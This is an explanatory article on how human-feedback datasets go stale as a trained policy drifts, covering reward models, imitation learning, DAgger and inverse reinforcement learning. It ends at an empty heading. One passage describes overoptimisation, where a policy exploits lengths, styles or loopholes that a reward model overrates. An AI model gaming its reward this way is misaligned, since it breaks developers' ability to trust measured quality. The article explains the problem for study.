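# Learning from human feedback when a fixed dataset goes stale as the policy changes

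## What does it mean for a feedback dataset to go stale?

Learning from human feedback is a family of machine-learning methods in which people demonstrate the behaviour they want or judge the system's behaviour, and a training algorithm turns their examples and judgements into a goal for the system. Engineers use it when nobody can write a formula for the goal, for example for what makes a summary good or how a household robot should move around people. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) already described it as the main strategy for fine-tuning large language models before release.

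Collecting feedback takes money and people's time, so developers usually collect a batch and train on it for a long while. Training changes the system, and the dataset goes stale once the system behaves in ways that none of the people who gave feedback ever saw. Every entry may still be true, but the entries describe the behaviour of an earlier system.

### The policy and what it produces

The policy, the learner's rule for choosing what to do, is the part that changes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a map from each state (the situation the learner is in) to a probability distribution over actions. For a robot, the state might be the camera image and joint positions, and the action a motor command. For a language model, the state is the prompt and the action is the response. The model produces the response one token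 (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

Every policy has a distribution over outputs. If you ask a chatbot the same question a thousand times, some answers will turn up often and others hardly ever. A policy also has a distribution over situations, because each action helps determine the next state. A badly driven car ends up close to the kerb, where a well-driven car never goes, and small errors can compound from there. A language model has less influence over its situations, since users write the prompts, but each token becomes part of the context for the next one, and in a long conversation the early answers shape the later questions. When training changes the policy, both distributions shift, which is called policy drift.

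### Demonstrations and preference labels

Human feedback takes many forms, but the two that matter most for this problem are demonstrations and preference labels. A demonstration is a recorded example of an expert acting or answering. A preference label records which of two outputs a human thinks is better. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both with a student who asks how to reply to a professor about a late assignment. The demonstration is a good answer, which advises the student to apologise, explain briefly and promise a new date. The preference data add a bad answer, which advises the student to say only that they were busy, and record that the human prefers the polite one.

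A demonstration gives the right behaviour for a situation, whatever the learner is currently doing. A preference label ranks two outputs, usually both written by some version of the model. It contains no information about a third output, and the preferred output of the two may be mediocre.

Preference labels became popular anyway, because they are easier to get. As Kaufmann and colleagues point out, demonstrations require somebody who can do the task well, and people often don't demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. Judging behaviour takes less skill. The modern version of the method goes back to *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), in which a person compared short stretches of a learning agent's behaviour. The aim was to get behaviour the person preferred while asking as few questions as possible, which is reasonable but also leads to stale datasets.

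### The usual pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the sequence of steps that most later work adopted. It describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, with a team of 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote demonstrations for a dataset of about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, is a form of behaviour cloning, the supervised training of a policy to copy the actions in demonstrations.

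Next, the contractors ranked the models' answers to about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs. The researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that gives any answer a score. Finally, they ran reinforcement learning on another 31,000 prompts, which had no human labels. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the policy in small steps to make high-scoring answers more likely. Zeng and colleagues still present this as the standard pipeline.

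The link between labels and scores is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each output has a hidden value r, and that the chance of a human preferring output a to output b depends on the difference:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two responses have equal scores, the chance that a labeller prefers the first is 50%. If the first leads by 1, the chance is 73%, and if it leads by 3, the chance is 95%. The formula therefore allows for labellers who disagree or make mistakes. It uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score changes nothing, and someone has to choose the zero point. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) shifted the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero.

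Training the reward model means finding scores under which the recorded choices are likely. For a pair with winner w and loser l, the loss is

loss = −log sigmoid(r(w) − r(l))

and training lowers its average over the dataset. A pair that the model ranks correctly, with a lead of 1, costs 0.31. The same pair ranked the wrong way round by the same margin costs 1.31. Notice which outputs exert any pressure here: only those in the dataset. An output of a kind that never came up still receives a score, but that score is an extrapolation.

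Stiennon and colleagues did not let the policy chase the score freely. In their version, the reward for answering prompt x with response y is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)]

where π is the current policy, π_SFT the supervised model it started from, and β a number the developer picks. Averaged over the current policy's responses, the logarithm is the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence), a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two policies are identical. A policy that once split its answers evenly between two responses and now always gives the first has moved 0.69 from its starting point.

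Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for this penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the outputs from straying too far from those in the reward model's training data. So researchers knew of the danger by 2020 and already had a way to limit it. The penalty doesn't eliminate drift, though, and β can't be set very high, because a value that kept the policy from changing at all would also keep it from learning.

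### Where the mismatch comes from

In the InstructGPT project, the responses that people labelled came mostly from supervised policies, with some from policies that had already gone through reinforcement learning. Stiennon and colleagues used a wider mix of summaries, drawn from the current policy, the initial policy, human writers and various baselines. Both teams noted that developers can repeat the cycle by collecting new comparisons on the latest policy. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) analyses the simplest case, in which every labelled pair comes from the supervised model and nobody collects more, so from the first update onwards the policy in training differs from the one that wrote the labelled responses.

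On-policy data come from the current policy, and off-policy data come from any other source, including earlier versions of the same model. These terms can be misleading here, because PPO counts as an on-policy algorithm even though it relies on off-policy data. It learns from responses the policy has just written, but the reward model that scores them was trained on older human judgements of off-policy responses.

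Ackermann and colleagues show why this can matter even with unlimited labels. Suppose one reward model best fits human choices between the old policy's responses, and another best fits human choices between the current policy's responses. On the current responses, the first can at most equal the second, and it will typically do worse once the policy has moved. More labels on old responses don't close the gap. They call this covariate shift under misspecification. Covariate shift means that the inputs a model receives change while the correct answer for each input stays the same. Misspecification means that no setting of the model's parameters reproduces the true function everywhere. For example, the straight line that best fits a curve depends on which stretch of the curve was measured. The argument depends on misspecification, but this is a mild assumption, since hardly anyone would claim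 that a neural network can match human judgement exactly on every possible text.

Real datasets are also finite, and then a second weakness appears, which is thin coverage. Coverage is how well a dataset represents the outputs that a given policy produces. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, turn it into a number. Their coefficient C compares how often the current policy produces each response with how often the response occurred in the reward model's training distribution:

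C = √(1 + χ²(current distribution ‖ training distribution))

Here χ² is another measure of distance between distributions, and it increases sharply when rare responses become common. C equals 1 when the distributions are identical. Tang and colleagues prove that the error in the policy's estimated average reward is at most C times the reward model's root-mean-square error on its own training distribution.

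Suppose one kind of answer made up 1% of the labelled responses and makes up half of what the policy writes now, with everything else unchanged. C is then about 5, so a reward model with a typical error of 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, could misjudge the new policy's average reward by up to 0.25. The actual error may be smaller, because a reward model may generalise well to answers it has little data on, but the guarantee is weaker. There is no guarantee for responses that had zero probability under the old policy. A language model gives every possible response some tiny probability, as Ackermann and colleagues observe, but a dataset of some tens of thousands of pairs contains only the responses that were actually sampled.

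Tang and colleagues also split C into a part for prompts and a part for responses. The prompts can become unlike those in the reward model's training data, for instance because the users have changed, even if the policy still responds in its old style. Policy drift in a chatbot mainly changes the responses, while the prompts stay similar to those in the training data.

A stale dataset causes more trouble than it would if the policy changed at random, because reinforcement learning moves the policy towards high scores. A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Casper and colleagues note that the reward model tends to be inaccurate away from its training data, which is "precisely where the policy will learn to go". The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists what a policy may find there, such as lengths, formats, styles and loopholes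 that were rare when people did the labelling. If labellers happened to favour the longer of two short answers, a reward model may treat length as a sign of quality, and the data doesn't show when extra length stops helping.

The result is overoptimisation, in which training keeps raising the learned score while true quality stalls or falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the term more strictly, only for the regime in which a rising score lowers true reward. To measure overoptimisation without paying people to judge every checkpoint, researchers often replace the human judges with a large reward model, called a gold reward model, as in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022).

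### Changing tastes and lagging samples

Two other problems have very similar names. In one, people's preferences change over time. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) call this preference drift in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, and attribute it to new information, shifts in who is answering, and social influence. They extend the Bradley–Terry model so that the value of a response depends on when someone judged it, and they give older labels less weight during training. With a discount factor of 0.9 per time step, a label ten steps older than the newest one counts for about a third as much.

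Judging labels by their age, as Son and colleagues do, makes sense when old labels have become false. Under policy drift, the old labels are still true and their age doesn't matter. A label made this morning on a pair of responses from last year's model is new, but it may be of little use for judging what the model writes today. A dataset can also go stale within a single training run, even if the labeller's tastes never change.

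The other problem comes from engineering. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner waits for every response in a batch to finish, so long responses delay the update. Asynchronous systems avoid this wait by having some machines generate responses while another updates the policy. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains that the learner may then make several updates before it uses a given response, so one batch can contain responses from several earlier versions of the policy. Engineers limit this delay in asynchronous systems such as *DORA* (2026), where the version that generated a response can be at most K updates behind the version being trained. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) divides the delay into the time spent generating a response and the time the response then waits to be used. It also reports that allowing longer delays slows early learning.

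This literature also uses the words "stale" and "policy drift". *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) distinguishes policy lag, the age of the sampling policy counted in updates, from policy drift, the distance between that policy's token probabilities and the learner's. Both concern the gap between the model that wrote a response and the model now learning from it. Human feedback goes stale through a different kind of drift, which is how far the policy has moved since people last judged its outputs. A lagging sample already has its reward, the system can reweight it by the ratio of new to old probability, and newer samples are coming. Missing human judgements have to be collected from people. A synchronous run has no lag, but it can still optimise against badly outdated preference labels.

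### A small example

Suppose an assistant's answers differ only in x, the number of paragraphs of explanation, from 0 to 4. The true value of an answer to the human is 4x − x². The first paragraph adds 3, the second adds 1, and each one after that lowers the value, so 2 is best. The old policy, whose answers people compared, writes 0 or 1 paragraphs. The expert who supplies demonstrations always writes 2.

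| Paragraphs of explanation (x) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value to the human (4x − x²) | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

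## How does imitation learning cope when the learner leaves the expert's path?

An assistant that copied the expert in this example perfectly would write two paragraphs every time and earn the full value of 4. Copying is enough there because each answer stands alone. In a task of many steps, an imperfect copy can end up in situations the expert never met, and the demonstrations don't show what to do in them. A competent driver, for example, rarely demonstrates how to get back from the edge of the road. Pomerleau's 1989 self-driving car, which had learned from a human's steering, would steer towards the edge and then fail to recover, as Laskey, Lee and colleagues recount in *DART* (2017).

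### How small errors add up

Behaviour cloning treats each recorded situation as a separate training example and minimises the average error over them. The policy therefore does well on the expert's mix of situations, but when it acts on its own it encounters a different mix, a case of covariate shift.

To see how bad this can get, suppose that the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε at each step, as long as it is still in the expert's situations. The task has T steps, and every bad step costs 1. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most ε. After that mistake the policy is somewhere the expert never went, and its low training error is no guide to how it will behave. In the worst case every remaining step is bad as well, so a first mistake at step t costs T − t + 1. Adding this up over all the steps gives

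expected cost ≤ ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

and the limit grows with the square of the task length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the limit as T²ε, a result that two of them had proved the year before. The larger figure also covers errors that cluster near the start of the task, where they do the most damage. It isn't just a loose estimate either, because there are problems on which the cost of cloning really does grow this way.

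In a 100-step task, a policy with a 1% chance of error at each step loses about 37 steps on average if it never recovers from a mistake. Step t is good only if every action up to that point was right, which has probability 0.99^t, and adding up the chances of a bad step over the whole task gives the total. If the policy corrects each mistake at the next step, it loses an average of 100 × 0.01 = 1 step.

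| Task length | Error rate per step | Steps lost with no recovery | Steps lost if the next step corrects each mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 37 | 1 |
| 200 | 1% | 114 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 200 | 0.1% | 18.8 | 0.2 |

Doubling the length of a run nearly quadruples the loss at the lower error rate but only triples it at 1%, because the loss can't exceed the number of steps in the run.

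*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of how one error leads to the next. Drivers who are braking now were usually braking a moment ago, so a policy that can see its own previous action learns to repeat it. On the road, one needless touch of the brake makes another likely, and the car keeps braking. An engineer who checks only the error on held-out demonstrations will miss this problem, because repeating the previous action predicts the recorded data very well.

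### When cloning works anyway

The quadratic bound describes the worst case, and cloning often does far better. Spencer and colleagues cloned expert policies on seven standard control tasks, using 25 demonstrations for each. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, the clone scored 4,605 on average and the expert 4,487. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the clone scored 3,258 and the expert 3,554. The worst result was on Ant, a four-legged robot, where the clone scored 3,353 and the expert 4,186, and scores varied a lot from run to run.

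They explain that these benchmarks are easy in the sense that the learner's model is flexible enough to represent the expert's policy exactly. Enough data can then bring ε down to zero, which makes T²ε zero too. At the other extreme, the learner can't represent the expert's policy and also reaches situations that the expert never visits. In that case, more demonstrations of the same kind don't help, and the learner needs further access to the expert.

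Spencer and colleagues call the middle case the Goldilocks regime. The learner still can't represent the expert exactly, but the expert visits every situation at least occasionally. If the learner never visits any situation more than B times as often as the expert does, the extra cost of cloning is at most TBuε. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With T = 100, ε = 1%, u = 1 and B = 5, the bound is 5 steps, compared with about 50 under the formula above. They speculate that many real robotics problems are of this kind.

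More generally, cloning can avoid the quadratic growth when it trains with the log loss, as Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*. This loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action. Most modern systems use it, including language models learning to predict the next token. Summed over a demonstration, it equals minus the log probability of the whole sequence of actions, so training fits entire runs and not just isolated steps.

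Their proof counts runs in which the learner and the expert disagree at least once. Up to the first disagreement both follow the same path, so the chance of a disagreement somewhere in the run is the same whichever of them is acting. This means that the learner's error doesn't grow when it takes over from the expert. Suppose there are n demonstrations and m candidate policies, and the expert always takes the same action in the same situation. With probability at least 1 − δ, the reward that the clone gives up compared with the expert is at most

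8 × R_max × ln(2m/δ) / n

where R_max is the largest total reward that a run can earn. With 1,000 candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 8.5% of R_max for a run of any length. If every step can earn up to 1, R_max equals T, and the limit on the loss grows in proportion to T instead of T².

This is consistent with the arithmetic above, which assumed a 1% error rate at every step. At that rate, 63% of 100-step runs and 87% of 200-step runs would contain a mistake. Under Foster and colleagues' conditions, the upper limit on the share of runs with a mistake depends on the number of demonstrations, not on the length of the run.

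Avoiding quadratic growth in T requires a policy that shares its parameters across steps, as a transformer does. With separate parameters for each step, ln m grows with T and the quadratic growth returns. If the expert acts partly at random, as human writers surely do, the error can fall as slowly as 1/√n, and in the worst case the number of demonstrations required again grows with T². This worst case does not arise in tasks where no single action changes the expected outcome by much.

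Most importantly, the candidates must include the expert's own policy (no misspecification). That is doubtful for a robot, since a human expert may see things that the robot's camera doesn't capture. If the expert's policy is missing, the error remaining at each step can again be multiplied by T. Foster and colleagues have a guarantee that avoids this, but it requires the best candidate to be close to the expert in a much stricter sense.

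Foster and colleagues' experiments meet the condition by design, because the learner has the same architecture as the expert network it copies. In a simulated walking task and in the Atari game BeamRider, the learner's shortfall didn't grow significantly with the length of the run. It did grow in a task where the model has to close a series of open brackets in the right order. They attribute this to the expert needing a more complex network for longer sequences.

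### Continuous actions

A policy can match an expert's discrete action exactly, but it will almost never exactly match a continuous one, such as a steering angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that the guarantees for discrete actions therefore don't carry over to continuous ones. Even when n samples are enough to learn a smooth function to within about 1/n, the learner may never hit the exact value, so a proof that relies on exact matches gives no useful bound.

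They then construct control problems in which the learner's error grows exponentially with T, even though the system is stable, so disturbances die away by themselves, and the expert's policy is smooth and deterministic. If the learner's policy is also smooth and deterministic, or adds noise that doesn't depend on the situation, its error when it acts can exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows like 1.05^T, up to a ceiling. This factor is about 130 for 100 steps and over 17,000 for 200.

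The construction relies on the learner not knowing the system. There are two possible machines, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps their own machine steady but would destabilise the other, and the demonstrations don't contain enough information to tell which machine the learner has. Doing nothing would be safe on both machines but would imitate neither expert. A policy that imitates the expert closely will destabilise one of the two, and small errors then grow exponentially. A different training algorithm doesn't help as long as the resulting policy is of the same simple kind. The result also covers inverse reinforcement learning, unless the learner can interact with the system.

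More complicated policies can help, such as those that commit to several actions at a time (action chunking) or generate actions through a random process that can vary with the situation (diffusion policies). Simchowitz and colleagues tested both on their worst-case system. Ordinary cloning built up large errors, a diffusion policy did better, and adding chunks of 4 or 8 actions improved the diffusion policy further. They also prove that ordinary cloning works if the expert's demonstrations are sufficiently spread out.

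It is hard to say how often real robots face the exponential case. In the same simulation, random commands and no commands both eventually did better than every learned policy, so the system is unusual. Foster and colleagues' walking task also has continuous actions, but the length of the run hardly mattered there. The discrete results are the relevant ones for language models, which pick from a finite list of tokens.

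### Asking the expert again

Ross and colleagues wanted the expert's advice in the situations that the learner actually reaches. Their algorithm is called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, and goes like this:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recording.
2. The learner performs the task, and the system records the situations it reaches.
3. The expert gives the action they would have taken in each of these situations.
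4. The new pairs of situation and action go into the dataset alongside all the earlier ones.
5. The learner trains again on the whole dataset, and the cycle continues from step 2.

At the end, the engineers keep the policy that did best in validation. They can also let the expert take some of the actions in step 2, with a probability that shrinks each round. Otherwise, a poor early policy may fill the dataset with situations that later policies will never reach.

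The old demonstrations stay in use, and the fresh labels cover the situations that were missing. (For preference labels, the counterpart is to have people compare the current policy's outputs.)

The guarantee comes from online learning, the theory of making repeated decisions as data arrive. Each new policy is the one that fits all the data so far best. Ross and colleagues show that, over enough rounds, such policies do nearly as well on average as the best single policy chosen in hindsight. At least one of them must therefore have a low error in its own situations. With enough data in each round, and a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, one of the policies satisfies

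cost of the learner ≤ cost of the expert + uTε + a constant

Here ε is the error of the best single policy on the situations collected over all the rounds, and u is again the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

The bound u applies when the learner takes the first few steps of a task and the expert finishes it. Giving the learner one more step makes a difference only if it errs on that step, which happens with average probability ε and does at most u damage. Extending the learner's part one step at a time until it does all T steps therefore adds at most uTε expected damage.

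u measures how hard it is for the expert to recover from a mistake. If a kart drifts to the left and the expert can steer it back within five steps, u is about 5, and a learner with a 1% error rate loses about 5 steps over a 100-step run. If the mistake sends the kart off a cliff, where the expert can't recover, u can be as large as T, and the loss can again grow quadratically with T.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, where a human expert steered around a track floating in space. The learner was a linear controller that steered from a 25-by-19-pixel image. Extra laps didn't help the policy trained only on expert laps, because most of them were similar and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds of about 1,000 data points each, and it didn't fall at all after 15. With SMILe, an older method that gradually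 mixes new policies into a random blend, the kart still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could simulate the consequences of each move. It always jumped well ahead of an obstacle, so the clone never learned what to do when Mario was standing against one, and he often got stuck there. DAgger's later rounds included these positions, along with the expert's moves for getting out. Mario then covered about 3,000 units per stage, out of a possible 4,200 or so. Leaving the expert in control for part of the early rounds gave 3,030, slightly more than the 2,980 without the expert in control, perhaps because the expert freed Mario and so produced more varied data.

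Both learners in these games were linear models, which are much too simple to represent a human driver or a planning program. Cloning should struggle under these conditions. Foster and colleagues prove that when the learner can represent the expert, no method of querying the expert improves on log-loss cloning across all problems, unless one makes further assumptions about the policies.

They do give examples in which querying helps for other reasons. In one, the expert's first decision follows a complicated pattern, but the second decision can easily repair a poor first one. Cloning has to learn the complicated pattern, while DAgger can learn just the repair. In another, one situation would reveal which policy the expert follows, but the expert never goes there. A learner that deliberately seeks out that situation learns very quickly, but DAgger doesn't benefit because it only asks about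 situations that come up along the way.

### Changing the demonstrations, or how much each one counts

DAgger requires a lot of work from the expert. Laskey and colleagues note that giving corrections is tedious for people, that a half-trained robot can get into dangerous situations, and that retraining after each round takes a lot of computation. In driving tasks, human experts also find it hard to give the right steering commands when the car isn't responding to them.

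An alternative, DART (Disturbances for Augmenting Robot Trajectories), adds random noise to the expert's commands during the demonstrations. For example, when the noise pushes a car a little to the left, the expert steers it back, and the correction becomes part of the data. The expert stays in control throughout, so the learner gets examples of recovery without having to drive badly itself.

The noise should resemble the errors of the finished policy, which doesn't exist yet, so DART works in rounds. After each batch of noisy demonstrations, it trains a policy and measures how that policy's actions differ from the expert's. The next round's noise follows the pattern of those differences, with its overall size scaled to a guess at the final policy's error. A bad guess makes the noise too weak to be useful or too strong for the expert to handle comfortably.

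Laskey and colleagues report that DART matched DAgger on simulated walking tasks. On the hardest task, which used a humanoid robot, DART took as little as a third of DAgger's computing time. DART's noise lowered the expert's reward during data collection by only 5%, whereas DAgger ran policies that earned 80% less than the expert. When four people taught a physical robot to grasp objects in clutter, DART's policies did 62% better on average than those trained by ordinary behavior cloning. The theory assumes that noise doesn't change how the expert behaves, which may not hold for people. DART also brings no benefit if the learner can already represent the expert perfectly and has enough data.

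Spencer and colleagues propose ALICE (Aggregate Losses to Imitate Cached Experts), a method that leaves the demonstrations unchanged but adjusts how much each one counts. If a type of situation makes up 2% of the expert's steps but 10% of the learner's, each demonstration of it counts five times. ALICE runs the learner in a simulator to find out which situations it reaches. Training with the new weights changes the policy, which changes the weights again, so ALICE repeats the process many times and combines the losses from all the rounds.

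A demonstration stays valid whatever the learner does, so only its weight has to change. The extra cost is at most Tu(ε + γ), where ε is now the reweighted error and γ is the error in the estimated weights. This bound no longer includes the factor B, although the reweighted error may be larger than the ordinary error.

ALICE needs a good simulator and some demonstrations of every situation the learner reaches, because it can only reweight situations the expert visited. The weights can also become very large, so in practice Spencer and colleagues often make them more equal. Cloning did so well on the standard benchmarks that ALICE could not show an improvement, so the case for it is mostly theoretical. A variant of ALICE compares the situations that follow the learner's actions with those that follow the expert's. This approach is related to adversarial imitation, a form of inverse reinforcement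 learning.

### Language models and their teachers

A language model trained on human text learns to predict each word from the human's preceding words, but when it writes, it predicts from its own, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and it is the same problem as the car at the edge of the road. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a model gets the next item wrong 1% of the time when the previous item is correct. By his formula, the model makes about 29 mistakes on average when it generates 100 items from its own previous outputs.

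The effect can also be small. Ross and colleagues trained a system to read handwritten words one letter at a time. It recognised 82% of the letters when it read each one separately. Training with the correct previous letter as a clue raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger, which used the system's own previous guesses instead, raised it to 85.5%. A wrong guess does limited damage here because the system can still recognise the next letter from its image.

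An agent that works on a task over many turns is more exposed to this problem, since a bad edit to a program changes everything it sees afterwards. Developers can now give such agents something close to DAgger's expert, because a stronger language model can comment on every step without taking any human time. In on-policy distillation, the student model produces a response, and a stronger teacher model supplies the probability it would have given to each token. Training reduces the student's KL divergence from the teacher, averaged over the student's own outputs (the reverse KL divergence). If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gave it 5%, that token contributes log(0.5 / 0.05), or about 2.3, to the divergence estimate. The student gets detailed feedback on its own outputs, but the developer needs access to the teacher's probabilities, which many commercial models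 don't provide.

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, compared this with a version of DAgger for programming agents. The students were two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter coding model from the same family. On each turn, either the student or the teacher was chosen at random to act, and the teacher was chosen less often as training progressed. Even when the student acted, the teacher supplied its own action for the student to learn to copy. This requires only the teacher's text, not its probabilities. In a second version, based on an algorithm called AggreVaTe, the student began each task and the teacher finished it.

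They trained on 2,338 software tasks and tested on 466 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming issues. The table shows the share of test tasks each model solved.

| Training method | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| GRPO (reinforcement learning from test results) | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Cloning of successful teacher runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
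| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| AggreVaTe-style | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger-style | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The DAgger-style students beat on-policy distillation at both sizes, by 3.9 points for the smaller student and 3.6 for the larger. The smaller student's lead amounts to about 18 of 466 tasks. A 25% success rate on that many tasks has a standard error of about 2 points, so the lead is encouraging but not large. On a separate set of 100 tasks, the smaller student led by one task. The comparison with GRPO is less informative because GRPO trained on a subset of only 293 tasks.

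Li and colleagues also looked for covariate shift directly. They let the smaller student work on 100 tasks and measured its reverse KL divergence from the teacher in the situations it created. With cloning, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With the DAgger-style method, it fell to about 0.10 and stayed there. One would expect this if cloning teaches the student to behave well in the teacher's situations while the situations it creates grow less familiar.

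### When the expert has no good advice

Having the expert correct the learner works only if the expert knows what to do in the learner's situations. A weak student may ruin a programming task in the first few turns. The teacher then has to comment on an already failing conversation that it might never have produced itself. Its most likely next token may be a sensible continuation of a hopeless attempt. If the teacher is a language model, it also faces covariate shift, because its own training may have contained few such conversations.

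In the DAgger bound, u is larger when the expert is poor at recovering from mistakes, since one wrong action then keeps doing harm even after the expert takes over. A low measured error ε doesn't prevent this, because ε counts only disagreements with the expert, and the student can match the expert perfectly even when the expert is wrong. Similarly, the divergence that Li and colleagues measured is a distance from the teacher, not from a correct solution.

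Their results suggest that bad starts hold back on-policy distillation. After about 3,000 training samples, the smaller student solved 13% of a fixed set of 100 benchmark tasks with on-policy distillation and 20% with the DAgger-style method, in which the teacher took some of the turns and kept more of the early attempts on track. But each action the teacher takes leads to a situation the student might not have reached by itself, so the teacher's share of turns has to shrink as the student improves.

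## Why can inverse reinforcement learning keep using the same demonstrations?

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from the demonstrations, trains a policy on that reward, and reuses the same demonstrations each time the policy changes. Unlike DAgger, it doesn't need the expert to stay available during training.

Inverse reinforcement learning can keep using the same demonstrations because they can serve as a standard of comparison as well as instructions. A computer can run the current policy and compare the results with the recordings to find out how the policy's behaviour differs from the expert's. Nobody has to judge the new samples, because it is already known which behaviour came from the policy and which came from the expert.

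### The loop

The procedure goes like this:

1. The expert provides demonstrations, once.
2. The current policy performs the task, and the system records samples of what it does.
3. The system fits a reward function that scores the demonstrations above these samples.
4. Reinforcement learning changes the policy so that it earns more of this reward.
5. The cycle continues from step 2, with the same demonstrations and new samples.

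If the reward favours something and the policy overdoes it, the next samples contain more of it than the demonstrations do, so the next reward function penalises it. Training ends when no reward function of the allowed kind distinguishes the policy's samples from the expert's.

*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) describes an early version of inverse reinforcement learning by Abbeel and Ng. The reward is a weighted sum of features, measurable properties of a situation such as a car's speed. In each round, the algorithm looks for the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights, and stops once the margin is small enough. The earlier policies stay in the comparison, so a new reward can't simply lead the algorithm back to an old mistake.

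### Matching the expert's averages

Many reward functions are consistent with the same demonstrations. If the reward is zero everywhere, for example, then all behaviour is optimal, including the expert's. Different policies can also have the same feature averages. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settle the choice by taking the most random distribution over behaviours that still matches the expert's averages. It adds no preferences beyond those that the averages require. When actions have predictable results, the distribution is

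P(path) = exp(w · f(path)) / Z

where f(path) lists the feature totals along a path, w holds the weights, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A path with 1 more unit of reward is about 2.7 times as likely.

Training chooses the weights that make the demonstrations most likely. The log probability of a demonstration is w · f − log Z, and the derivative of log Z is the average of f under the model, so

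gradient = expert's feature average − policy's feature average

The expert's average comes from the demonstrations and never changes. Only the policy's average needs updating, and the computer can do that alone.

In the paragraph example, suppose the only feature is x, the number of paragraphs, so the reward is w times x. The expert's average is 2. The old policy writes 0 or 1 paragraphs equally often, so its average is 0.5 and the gradient is 2 − 0.5 = +1.5. This raises w, and the policy starts to write more paragraphs. If its average reaches 4, the gradient becomes 2 − 4 = −2, and w falls. The same demonstrations first pushed the policy towards longer answers and then towards shorter ones.

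Ziebart and colleagues tried the method on the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, recorded over 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles. The model's features described each road's type, speed and number of lanes, as well as the turns. Given the start and destination of a new trip, the model's most likely route covered 78.8% of the distance the driver took. The figure was 72.4% for a model that always chose the fastest route and 77.7% for the best competing inverse reinforcement learning method.

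When training has finished, the policy's average feature values match the expert's. If the true reward is a weighted sum of these features, the policy then gets as much reward as the expert, even if the learned weights are wrong.

### When the averages match and the behaviour doesn't

The guarantee fails when the features leave out something that matters. Suppose the weight starts at zero. In each round, it changes by the full gradient, and the policy then maximises the new reward.

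| Round | Paragraphs the policy writes | Gradient | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| 2 | 4 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | +2 | +1.5 |
| 4 | 4 | −2 | −0.5 |

The policy keeps alternating between 4 paragraphs and none. An engineer might combine the last two policies into one that writes 0 or 4 paragraphs with equal probability. This policy averages 2 paragraphs, as the expert does, so the gradient is zero and training stops. But its answers both have a true value of 0, while the expert's answer has a value of 4. Even the old policy was better, with an average value of 1.5.

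Choosing the most random distribution helps only a little here. When the average length is 2, that distribution gives each of the five lengths equal probability, and its average reward is 2, half the expert's.

The missing feature is x². Its average is 4 for the expert and 8 for the policy that mixes 0 and 4, so the gradient on this feature is −4, and the reward starts to penalize extreme lengths. Only a policy that always writes 2 paragraphs has an average x of 2 and an average x² of 4. The true value, 4x − x², is a weighted sum of these two features, so the guarantee now holds. In a real task, though, nobody has the formula for the true value, and it is hard to know which feature is missing.

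### Letting a network find the differences

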